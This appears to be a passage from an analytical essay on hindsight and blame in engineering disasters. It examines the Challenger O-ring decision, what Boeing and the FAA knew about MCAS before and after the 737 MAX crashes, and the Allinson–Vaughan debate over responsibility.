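Multiplying the first three numbers gives about 0.079 per joint. If a burned second ring fails one time in four, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is about 11%. If it fails half the time, which is one way to read Boisjoly's phrase "jump ball", the chance is about 22%. The committee's 90% interval under the one-in-four assumption was 1% to 12%, and the committee warned that the interval would be much wider if it included uncertainty about the last step.

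Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. By their estimate, waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of the danger, though a 2% chance of losing a crew is still alarming.

All of these estimates depend on the shape of the curve below 53°F, where there are no flights. The 23 flights span 28 degrees, from 53 to 81°F, and Challenger launched at 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest. A curve that flattened out below 53°F would fit the flights just as well as Simonoff's, but would give a 26% probability of damage at 31°F instead of 82%. A curve that steepened would also fit, and the flight data alone cannot show which curve is right.

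Statisticians soon debated this extrapolation problem, beginning with Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal (1991) in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the extrapolation "enormous" and argue that logistic regression is the wrong tool for it. Their model combines the flight data with experts' prior judgements of how likely damage is and how strongly temperature might affect it. It gives a range of probabilities, one for each assumed strength of the temperature effect. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, argues that data cannot settle which model holds outside their range, so the choice has to reflect how pessimistic or optimistic the decision-maker is.

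A regression like those done later would therefore not have settled the disagreement on the teleconference. The participants would still have had to use bench tests and their understanding of rubber to judge how a cold O-ring would behave.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he pointed out that none of the 13 charts set temperature against damage, and that they left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights. He drew the missing scatterplot, scoring each flight's damage by severity, with 51-C at 11 and 61-A at 4. He wrote that if the engineers had shown the right plot or table, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

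Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, replied that Tufte had misjudged what the engineers knew. They said the engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. Boisjoly had requested launch temperatures in September 1985, but nobody supplied them. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because a booster warms and cools slowly. When 51-C lifted off, the air was 64°F and the O-rings were about 53°F.

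Boisjoly had an obvious interest in this defence, and in his 1986 testimony he mentioned asking for data on how quickly the rings sprang back, not for launch temperatures. But flight 51-C supports the defence. The engineers could probably have collected air temperatures by telephone that afternoon, since one call to the launch centre had produced the forecast and the day's readings. A chart of air temperatures would have moved 51-C, the worst flight, from 53 to 64°F, close to several undamaged flights, and made the pattern much weaker. To draw Tufte's chart, someone would have had to spend the hours before the teleconference calculating O-ring temperatures for every flight.

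The reply also argues that Tufte plotted the wrong thing by combining erosion, heating and blow-by into one score, when the engineers feared blow-by in particular. They had two examples of it in the field joints, heavy black soot at 53°F and a lighter grey deposit over arcs of only 30 to 40 degrees at 75°F. Two flights are too few to establish a statistical trend, but Thompson's bench test made the comparison worrying. He squeezed a ring between two plates and then drew them slightly apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

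That test was also inconclusive. A joint opens fully in about 0.6 seconds, so the result at 75°F implied that rings should have failed on ordinary warm days. They had mostly sealed, presumably because gas pressure pushed them into place. Robison and colleagues also note that four motors had fired on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F without leaking.

"Representation and Misrepresentation: Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger" is probably wrong on one point, its claim that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. The 1988 committee's table, drawn from the Rogers Commission's report, gives a joint temperature for every flight whose boosters were recovered. These figures existed by the time Tufte wrote, but the engineers did not necessarily have them in January 1986.

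The managers also may not have made the mistake that many accounts attribute to them, of studying the seven flights with O-ring damage and forgetting the rest. Simonoff reports that nobody listed those seven flights that night, and that two Thiokol employees drew up the list later to illustrate the reasoning. If he is right, the participants were arguing mainly about two flights, and the well-known error is partly a reconstruction.

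Tufte's defenders claim even more for his chart. The AskTog column *Tog on Software Design* says it would have changed the engineers' message to "you will kill everyone aboard". The chart could not have supported that message, because it shows damage on flights that all returned safely. Dixon's claim that the engineers would "likely" have won their case with a scatterplot is more reasonable. Mulloy had asked for evidence that temperature mattered, and a plot of all the flights would have answered the objection about 61-A better than photographs did. But Thiokol's managers already accepted that cold would slow the rings. They approved the launch because they trusted the erosion margin and the second ring, and the chart gives no evidence about either.

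The stronger criticism is that NASA and Thiokol did not calculate the O-ring temperature for each flight in the eleven months between Thiokol's warning about cold in February 1985 and the teleconference. The work would have been tedious but not difficult. The engineers had less reason to do it while other explanations for the O-ring damage, such as the putty, seemed equally likely. But even without knowing about the accident, both organisations could have seen that a suspected cause was worth checking against their own records.

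### Predicting a failure and justifying a delay

Nobody could have predicted on 27 January that the joint would fail the next morning. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated a 13% risk, at which the shuttle would have survived about seven launches in eight, and they already knew which joint had failed and that temperature was the variable to study. The true risk may have been much higher, but nobody could have established that from the evidence available that night. Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

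Justifying a delay required much less evidence. By the same estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk of losing the crew by about 11 percentage points. Even if the benefit was a tenth of that, NASA accepted an added risk of about 1 in 90 of killing seven people to avoid a postponement. During the afternoon call, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or later that day. Mulloy feared that a 53°F limit could hold up launches until April, but he could have accepted a delay for this flight without adopting a permanent rule.

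The 53°F limit was hard to defend because it was just the temperature of the flight with the worst blow-by. Robison and colleagues explain that the engineers would have preferred no flights until the joint was fixed, but they had lost that argument in August, so they fell back on the limits of flight experience. Rejecting Thiokol's limit did not make 31°F safe, and McDonald told the Commission that he could see why NASA questioned 53°F but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F.

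The best evidence that the doubts justified a delay is what Hardy, at Marshall, said about twelve hours before the launch, while Thiokol was still advising against it. He thought the engineers' reasoning was poor, but said he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation. Hindsight cannot have influenced that statement, whereas it may have influenced Lucas and others, who said after the accident that they would have objected had they known how many engineers were opposed.

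## What did Boeing and the FAA know about MCAS, before and after the first crash?

On the evening before Challenger flew, engineers advised their managers not to launch. Nobody at Boeing is on record as giving comparable advice about MCAS before Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. Several engineers asked good questions, and some got wrong answers, but in the messages that investigators have published, none of them predicted a crash or asked Boeing to hold back the aircraft. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA had seen what a false sensor reading could do, so hindsight is a much bigger problem when reading documents written before it than those written after.

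Most of the documents come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff collected about 600,000 pages of records. The staff chose what to quote after both crashes had happened, so Dekker's criticisms of accident reports apply to their account too. They call one engineer's concern "remarkably prophetic" and twice use "in hindsight" when describing warnings. But the emails they quote predate the crashes, and their wording is often more limited than the staff's summaries.

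### A slow reaction in a simulator

The simulator result that a Boeing test pilot found "catastrophic" comes from an email an engineer sent to two test pilots on 1 November 2012. The House committee summarises the test as an "uncommanded MCAS activation", while the engineer described it as a stabilizer runaway during a wind-up turn, the steep test manoeuvre that had led Boeing to add MCAS. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to switch off power to the stabilizer.

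The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure "hazardous", assuming trained pilots would respond quickly, or "catastrophic", assuming "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The rating affected the design because, under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. The committee quotes this principle from guidance on small aircraft, but it also applies to airliners. Boeing chose "hazardous", and MCAS went into service relying on one sensor.

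Two pilots are far too few to show how often airline crews would react slowly, and airline crews don't fly wind-up turns. But the result gave Boeing a reason to test more pilots, since one of its own professionals had missed the expected reaction time by a wide margin. The engineer raised the problem in the same email, so recognizing it didn't require knowledge of the crashes.

Boeing restated the result in six internal documents, called coordination sheets, between July 2015 and June 2018. At least four authorized representatives, Boeing employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf, prepared, reviewed, approved or received the sheets. The two most senior managers on the MAX told the House committee that they had not known of the result. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview in May 2020. Boeing could find no record that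 anyone had sent the sheets to the FAA.

Teal also said he had "always known" that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. Many other failures are also catastrophic without intervention. The simulator result was useful because it provided evidence about whether pilots would intervene in time.

### One sensor and a stronger MCAS

On 17 December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the software checked the reading. MCAS was vulnerable, but the email is evidence only that someone thought to ask, not that anyone knew of the vulnerability at the time.

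The vulnerability also mattered less in 2015 than it did later. MCAS then activated only when both the G-force and the angle of attack were high, so a false angle reading in ordinary flight should not have triggered it by itself. It could also move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. A reader thinking of the crashes will probably picture the later, stronger system and find the question more alarming than it was.

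Early in 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, approved a redesign that let MCAS work at those speeds, where G-forces would not be high. The redesigned MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before, which made the risk the engineer had asked about in December much more serious.

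Boeing did not redo its safety analysis to match. In a presentation to the FAA on 17 December 2018, which the House committee obtained, Boeing acknowledged three gaps:

- The table of hazards still used the preliminary limits on MCAS's power.
- Engineers had completed their study of single and multiple failures before the redesign and had not repeated it.
- That study had identified a false angle-of-attack reading as a possible failure but had not analysed it, "per Engineering judgment".

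Boeing maintained that none of this broke FAA rules, and a draft FAA review in February 2019 reached the same conclusion. Even if that is correct, making a system four times as powerful is an obvious reason to check whether the old safety analysis still holds. This is stronger evidence against Boeing than the 2015 email, because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the accidents.

In June 2016 Boeing's engineers came closest to describing what later happened. On 13 June a test pilot in a low-speed manoeuvre found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft (adjust the stabilizer so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the controls). Two days later an authorized representative asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack or speed reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately".

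Another engineer asked on 16 June 2016 whether MCAS's repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied on 20 June that they did not think so, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". That exception fairly describes the last minutes of flight 610, but at the time it was a qualification in an otherwise reassuring email.

According to the notes of a meeting on 22 June, the participants discussed what would happen if a sensor wrongly read high and set off MCAS. They concluded that other systems would react too, including the stick shaker (which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall), that MCAS "is small in comparison", and that no redesign was needed. They evidently no longer believed that MCAS would shut down.

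Boeing later told the House committee that these discussions had covered the possibility of a faulty sensor causing MCAS to activate repeatedly. The engineers and test pilots had decided that crews could manage this with well-understood techniques, and that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation. Boeing recorded that reasoning in an email summary but left it out of the formal certification records.

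The reasoning holds if the pilot fully reverses each MCAS activation. If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back 2.5 degrees, the twentieth activation is no more dangerous than the first. But if the pilot moves it back only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer is 3 degrees out of position after three activations. In a simulator test that Boeing could have run in 2016, Indonesian investigators found that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column was too heavy to move.

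So by June 2016 a group at Boeing had recorded the hazard and had the information needed to assess it. They did not believe it was serious. As at Marshall, they may have been sincere, but that doesn't establish whether competent engineers should have believed the same.

### Pilots as the backup

The best defence of Boeing's engineers is that they relied on an assumption the FAA shared. A runaway stabilizer was a familiar emergency, and pilots had memorised how to stop it by switching off the stabilizer's electric power. FAA guidance assumed they would recognise the problem and do this within about four seconds. Boeing expected an MCAS fault to look like any other runaway, so the crew was the backup for the single sensor.

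In 2019 an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies to support the reaction times in that guidance, and concluded from past accidents that pilots may take significantly longer. The FAA therefore shares the blame for the assumption. An engineer who used the official figure was following normal practice, although Boeing's own simulator result suggested that the figure was too optimistic.

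The NTSB found in its September 2019 recommendations that Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated unexpectedly, but not all the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. On the two flights that crashed and on the Lion Air flight of 28 October, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB also pointed out that existing federal rules required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action it would have to take. Boeing could have known about this requirement before the accidents.

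*The Skill Assumption* (van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Delft University of Technology researchers and a KLM pilot, explains why the fault was hard to recognise. It starts from a model of human behaviour by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in which people can carry out a memorised routine quickly once they recognise the pattern that calls for it. If they don't recognise a pattern, they have to reason out what is happening, which is slow and prone to error. So a pilot can know the runaway procedure perfectly and still not realise when to use it.

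The checklist applied when the stabilizer moved "continuously" without a command. On older aircraft, this usually happened when a switch stuck after the pilot used it and the stabilizer kept moving in the direction the pilot had chosen. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and against the pilot's corrections. The 737's speed trim system also moved the stabilizer by itself for several seconds at a time in normal flight, so some unexplained movement was routine. Meanwhile, the failed sensor produced conflicting speed and altitude readings and set off the stick shaker.

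Van Paassen and colleagues warn that people who know the outcome are quick to judge the pilots' actions wise or unwise. They raise hindsight bias to defend the crews, but their argument also weakens Boeing's position, because the less an MCAS fault looked like a runaway stabilizer, the less reason Boeing had for relying on the pilots as a backup. Boeing's engineers could have worked out most of the competing warnings beforehand, because they knew which instruments used the sensor. Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a list of nine effects that a false reading could have.

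The paper analyses the two accidents but does not test its explanation on pilots in a simulator. The explanation also fits the second crash less well, because recognising the fault was not the crew's only difficulty. Ethiopian investigators reported in April 2019 that the crew had cut power to the stabilizer, but could not move it by hand and later turned the power back on.

Boeing had other reasons to doubt a design with one sensor. Bloomberg, quoted by the House committee, counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other causes had damaged angle-of-attack sensors on US aircraft. The count shows that such damage was a known problem, but reporters compiled it after the crashes, and it doesn't give a failure rate without the number of flights. Boeing had also put a version of MCAS with more safeguards on a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used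 at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing therefore already knew how to build these features, though the tanker doesn't prove that the airliner needed them.

An earlier 737 accident had raised similar issues. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 crashed while approaching Amsterdam, killing nine people. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, and the crew did not notice the falling speed in time. The throttle used the left altimeter even when the pilots were using the autopilot that relied on the right one.

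The Dutch Safety Board asked Dekker to study the crew's part in the accident, but did not publish his study until January 2020. He found that Boeing's design was partly responsible, and that the pilots' manuals and training had not prepared them for the way the throttle selected its altimeter. He did not use his principle of local rationality to excuse the manufacturer. The study dates from 2009, before MCAS was on any airliner, so it does not discuss the MAX. The accident had nevertheless shown Boeing that one bad sensor could make an automatic system on a 737 act wrongly and leave a crew with little time to understand why.

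### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The charge that Boeing concealed MCAS is separate from the charge that it knew MCAS was dangerous. A company can hide a system it believes is safe, for instance to avoid the cost of training pilots to use it. Saying the danger was unclear doesn't answer the charge of concealment, which concerns what employees disclosed and why. The documents support the two charges to different degrees.

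| Document | Who had it | Evidence that Boeing knew of the hazard | Evidence of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator email, November 2012 | One engineer and two test pilots, later the readers of six internal sheets | Yes, for a pilot who reacts slowly | Weak: no rule specifically required Boeing to share it |
| Notes on describing MCAS, May–June 2013 | A project team, its manager and an authorized representative | None | Strong: the notes give the motive |
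| Question about one sensor, December 2015 | Engineers | Partial: a question, with no finding | None |
| Request to drop MCAS from the pilots' manual, March 2016 | Mark Forkner and an FAA official | None | Depends on whether Forkner knew of the redesign |
| Emails and meeting notes, June 2016 | Engineers and test pilots | Strong, though they judged the hazard minor | Weak: no sign of a wish to hide it |
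| Forkner's messages, November 2016 | Forkner and a colleague | Little: they concern when MCAS operated | Relevant to what he told the FAA afterwards |

The 2013 notes are the clearest evidence of motive. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. On 7 June 2013 an employee summarised a team's concern that emphasising that MCAS was new could bring "greater certification and training impact". The team planned to call the system MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. An authorized representative, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, agreed to the plan.

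Boeing replied to the House committee in September 2020 that its employees had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA this information and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But a company can mention a system repeatedly and still present it in a way that discourages scrutiny. The 2013 notes are good evidence that a team planned to do this, but they do not show that senior executives took part or that anyone wanted to hide a danger.

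The way the FAA organised its work made the problem worse. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Two separate plans covered MCAS. The international panel found that information about MCAS was fragmented and went to "disconnected groups", and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the redesign. Boeing says it told the FAA about the expanded system several times and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because the people who saw the test flights did not decide what pilots needed to learn.

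Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA group that decided on training. At 11:16 a.m. on 30 March 2016, about three hours after the meeting that approved the redesign, he asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. (Two footnotes in the House committee's report say 3 March, but its text and other notes say 30 March.) He wrote that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told Forkner about that morning's decision.

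On 15 November 2016 Forkner messaged a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant in the sim on me" and had become active at low speed. He added that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. The full exchange suggests that Forkner's statement in March was an honest mistake, though people who quote it as a confession often leave out "unknowingly".

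The November messages matter more as evidence of whether he later misled the FAA. On 17 January 2017 he asked the agency to remove MCAS from its table of differences between 737 models as well. Prosecutors later quoted him as giving the same reason as before, that MCAS operated far outside normal flight. If he had understood in November that this was no longer true, he misled the FAA, but he may have believed what he wrote if he thought the simulator was malfunctioning, as his lawyers later argued. Either way, the messages do not show that he knew MCAS relied on one sensor or could bring down an aircraft.

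There is less doubt about what Boeing and the FAA knew of a related problem with the alert meant to warn pilots when the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that a software error had disabled this alert on more than 80% of the aircraft. According to the House committee, Boeing planned to fix the error in 2020, kept delivering aircraft, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing therefore knew that the aircraft lacked a feature the FAA had required, though it may have thought the alert unimportant.

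The committee lists a "culture of concealment" as one of its five themes, but it also writes that it is "difficult to know" whether Boeing's silence about MCAS was intentional deception or poor judgement. For the simulator result and the June 2016 emails, that uncertainty fits the evidence better than concealment does. The case for deliberate withholding is stronger for the 2013 plan and the disabled alert.

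### The five months between the crashes

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the Lion Air accident. It warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could repeatedly push the nose down, for up to ten seconds at a time, until the pilots cut power to the stabilizer. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that mentioned "possible impact with terrain". Neither document named MCAS. An FAA manager had removed the name from a draft of the directive.

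Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, explained that the name MCAS might have confused pilots in an emergency because it was not in their manuals. The FAA had earlier let Boeing remove the name from the manuals. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the directive did not give pilots a proper understanding of MCAS or require any training on it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information.

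Within two weeks of the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had recorded the hazard and believed it could kill, and the people who would decide what to do had this information. It was still uncertain whether written instructions would be enough to protect the next crew.

There were reasons to think so. The crew that flew the same aircraft on 28 October had saved it by cutting power to the stabilizer, and every airline had now been told to do that if the same problem occurred. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators were still looking into the aircraft's maintenance. Boeing told American Airlines' pilots on 27 November that it expected to finish new software in about six weeks.

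Evidence available at the time also gave reasons for doubt. The crew of 28 October had needed a third pilot's help. In its bulletin, Boeing listed the possible warnings without telling pilots that several might come at once. In 2016 a researcher at the University of North Dakota had concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock. Boeing also had its 2012 simulator result, which it still did not share with the FAA or the airlines.

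On 11 December an FAA board considered an analysis that projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, even assuming that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for the fix, which it expected by July 2019. On 17 December Boeing gave the FAA the presentation that listed the gaps in the safety analysis.

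In January 2019, almost two years after certifying the aircraft, the FAA began its own review, which the Transportation Department's inspector general called the agency's first detailed analysis of MCAS. That same month Boeing was still arguing that MCAS did not change the knowledge or skills pilots needed, and it proposed training that consisted only of reading. Between the two crashes Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

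The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, defended the decision to keep the plane flying. In December 2019, House committee staff asked him whether the single sensor, the redesign, the missing risk assessment and the disabled alert had raised serious red flags for him after the first crash. He said they had not, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene. He gave this answer nine months after the second crash, so hindsight does not explain it. He was still relying on that assumption even though both accidents had called it into question.

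Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, however, told Congress in October 2019 that if Boeing had known after the first crash everything it had since learned, it would have made a different decision about keeping the MAX in service. This is plausible but is little help in judging the original decision, because what Boeing had since learned included the second crash, in Ethiopia. Boeing already knew the main technical facts by mid-November 2018. The second crash added strong evidence that a crew could still lose the aircraft after Boeing had sent out its instructions.

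Boeing also held back evidence from the FAA during these months. It gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, before the second crash, but the FAA did not receive them until October. The messages would have given the FAA another reason to question what Boeing had told it about MCAS, although it could not have learned from them how to fix the system.

### What the courts decided

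Courts considered what was known about MCAS in three cases, each involving a different legal question. They did not rule in any of the three on whether Boeing's engineers should have foreseen the crashes.

Federal prosecutors charged Forkner in October 2021 with defrauding Boeing's customers by misleading the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign and that his messages described a faulty simulator. On 23 March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all four remaining counts. The verdict means prosecutors did not prove criminal fraud beyond reasonable doubt. It does not establish what he understood in November 2016, and it did not concern the engineers who discussed the faulty sensor in June.

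In Delaware, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. On 7 September 2021 the state's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claims against the board. Under Delaware law, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most important risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. The shareholders alleged both, saying that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the Lion Air crash mainly as a publicity problem.

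The directors could not defend themselves just by saying that nobody had told them about MCAS, because part of the complaint was that they had made no arrangement to be told. The judge also accepted that the first crash could count as a warning the board had ignored. Hindsight is less of a worry there than with the 2015 email, since directors could see that the first crash was serious without knowing about the second. But the court had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the case settled for $237.5 million before a trial could test them.

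In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions, including payments of more than $2.5 billion. In that agreement Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. The charge concerned concealment, and Boeing did not admit that anyone had known MCAS was likely to cause a crash.

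The victims' families objected that they had been given no say. In October 2022, according to the Justice Department's history of the case, Judge Reed O'Connor recognised more than a dozen relatives and representatives of people killed in the crashes as representing crime victims. Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023. In May 2024, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected that deal in December.

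The department and Boeing reached a new agreement in 2025 that avoided a prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures, and O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November (Fortune, 2025). He said he had no authority to refuse, but that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

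The families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled that the department had not violated their rights under the law on crime victims. *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reports that they then asked all the court's judges to review the decision. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026), published on 26 May, reports that the court refused to rehear the case because it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. Boeing's 2021 admission has therefore never led to a conviction, and no jury has heard the evidence against the company on that charge.

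## When does the appeal to hindsight excuse too much?

No court has ruled on whether Boeing's engineers should have foreseen the crashes, and anyone judging this now already knows that two aircraft were lost. Hindsight is therefore a reason not to judge those engineers too harshly. But every failure is easier to see afterwards, so this argument, taken far enough, would mean never blaming anyone.

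Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, came close to that position when he reviewed Vaughan's book in *Spacemen behaving badly* (Times Higher Education, 1996). He agreed that, judged by its outcome, the Challenger launch was a mistake, but he thought it unclear what the participants should have done differently. He compared that question to asking in 1996 what mistake had allowed the Golden Gate Bridge to collapse in 1997, which nobody could answer without knowing how the bridge would fail.

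The bridge comparison doesn't fit Challenger. Before the launch, engineers had named the joint, explained how cold might stop it sealing and recommended waiting. The equivalent would be engineers reporting corroded cables in 1996 and asking the authorities to close the bridge in high winds. What the authorities could have done would then be fairly clear, and the dispute would be about whether they had good reason not to do it.

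### Allinson's case against Vaughan

The philosopher Robert Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects to Vaughan's description of the launch as a mistake that grew out of "the banality of organizational life". He thinks this treats managers as cogs who could not have acted otherwise. He argues instead that NASA did not put safety first and that particular people chose badly.

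He first points out that nobody forced NASA to use this technology. Four companies submitted booster designs, and Thiokol's ranked last for engineering. NASA also chose a shuttle that gave the crew no way to escape during launch. McDonnell Douglas had proposed a system in which a wire would burn through if an O-ring leaked, shutting off the boosters' thrust and firing escape rockets.

These facts show that NASA had alternatives, but they are little help in judging the managers of 1986, who inherited the design. Allinson writes that NASA operated with "known defects", but NASA chose Thiokol before the 1977 pressure test revealed that the joint opened. He also uses hindsight when he argues that a parachute on the crew cabin would have saved all seven people, because nobody knew beforehand that the cabin would break away largely intact.

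Allinson's argument about evidence is stronger. He holds that a decision to keep flying should rest on performance data free from strong signs of danger. He borrows an example from Richard Feynman. Gas had burned only a third of the way through the O-rings, and Feynman objected to the claim that this gave them a safety factor of three. He compared the O-rings, which were not supposed to erode, to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Feynman said such a bridge has no safety factor at all, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

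Allinson also criticises NASA management's estimate that a launch had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a crash. The assessors had started with words such as "remote" and then assigned a number to each word. Feynman used past performance to estimate the risk at about 1 in 100.

Feynman said this after the accident, but one can check his reasoning without knowing about the accident. A vehicle with a 1-in-10 chance of being lost on each launch would still complete 24 launches safely about 8% of the time, and one with a 1-in-100 chance would do so about 79% of the time. So no one could tell from the shuttle's 24 safe flights whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

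Allinson's standard is too strict if it means that any sign of trouble must ground an experimental vehicle, because the shuttle came back from every mission with problems in many parts. A more workable standard would require an explanation of unexpected damage that covers every way it could become fatal. Thiokol's erosion limit did not meet this standard because it did not apply to a ring that failed to seal.

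Allinson next objects that NASA never told the crew about the O-ring concerns. He quotes a representative of the astronaut office who told the Rogers Commission, "We were not aware of any concern with the O-rings". Vaughan's account offers an innocent explanation, since managers who consider a risk ordinary see no reason to announce it. But the crew had a right to be told even if managers were not worried. By the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had advised against it, and the seven people aboard had more at stake in that disagreement than anyone on the teleconference.

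Finally, Allinson denies that the teleconference was routine, and the first-hand accounts support him. Allan McDonald's remark that night about a board of inquiry suggests that he did not see the decision as routine, and Roger Boisjoly felt that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan agrees that the call was unprecedented in several ways, and argues that people followed their usual procedures when they needed different ones. She also says all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe, and that the one exception had not spoken during the call. This is hard to reconcile with Boisjoly's actions, since he spoke at length and then wrote in his notebook that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe.

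### Explaining and excusing

The most serious charge in Allinson's essay is that Vaughan relieves everyone of responsibility. He quotes her view that the group was unlikely to have decided otherwise, given the cultures its members belonged to. He replies that, by that reasoning, nobody should have been condemned at Nuremberg.

Vaughan does not think that explaining a decision excuses it. She writes that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm", but that punishment "does not go far enough". She includes Adolf Eichmann among her examples of people who came to see terrible acts as normal, and she plainly does not mean to excuse him. She also wants to hold senior officials responsible. In her account, NASA's leaders, Congress and the White House set up the tragedy by promising routine, economical space flight. She suggests that regulators could hold top administrators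 accountable for their subordinates' acts by requiring the administrators to match their goals to their resources. She is harder on senior officials than the Rogers Commission was, although she adds that they meant no harm either.

Vaughan does not think that disasters are inevitable. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), she writes that both shuttle accidents "might have been prevented", and that their long histories gave people more opportunity to step in. She compares NASA with American air traffic control, which also worked to tight schedules with too little government money but avoided comparable disasters. Airliners are standardised and the shuttle was experimental, so the comparison cannot show exactly what NASA should have done, but it does show that an organisation can be short of money and still stay safe.

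Vaughan could reply to Allinson that people might have prevented the accident in earlier years, but that the decision was almost settled by the last evening. What happened that evening is evidence against this. The same people, working in the same culture, first recommended against launching, and George Hardy of Marshall said he would not overrule them. The launch went ahead because four managers reversed that recommendation during a half-hour break.

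Her case against relying on punishment is based on what happened after Challenger. The managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or took early retirement, yet NASA lost Columbia seventeen years later in much the same way. Replacing people was not enough, but this doesn't show that blaming them was useless. NASA had also failed to give its new safety office the authority the Rogers Commission asked for, and later decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the improvements NASA had made.

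The larger difficulty is that Vaughan chooses between "mistake" and "misconduct", and neither word fits negligence, in which people sincerely believe that something is safe but have not taken the care that the danger called for. Allinson complains that "mistake" sounds like pressing the wrong button. Vaughan uses "misconduct" to mean knowingly breaking rules or ethical standards, and her evidence against it is fairly good, though Marshall did break its rules by failing to report a launch constraint.

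Suppose a driver's brakes have been grinding for a month, but he believes the car is safe because it has always stopped. Nobody could predict that he will crash on today's trip, and he probably won't. Driving without having the brakes checked is still unreasonable, because the noise is a reason for concern, a check is cheap and a failure could kill someone. If he does crash, nobody will have predicted it, but he still should not have been driving.

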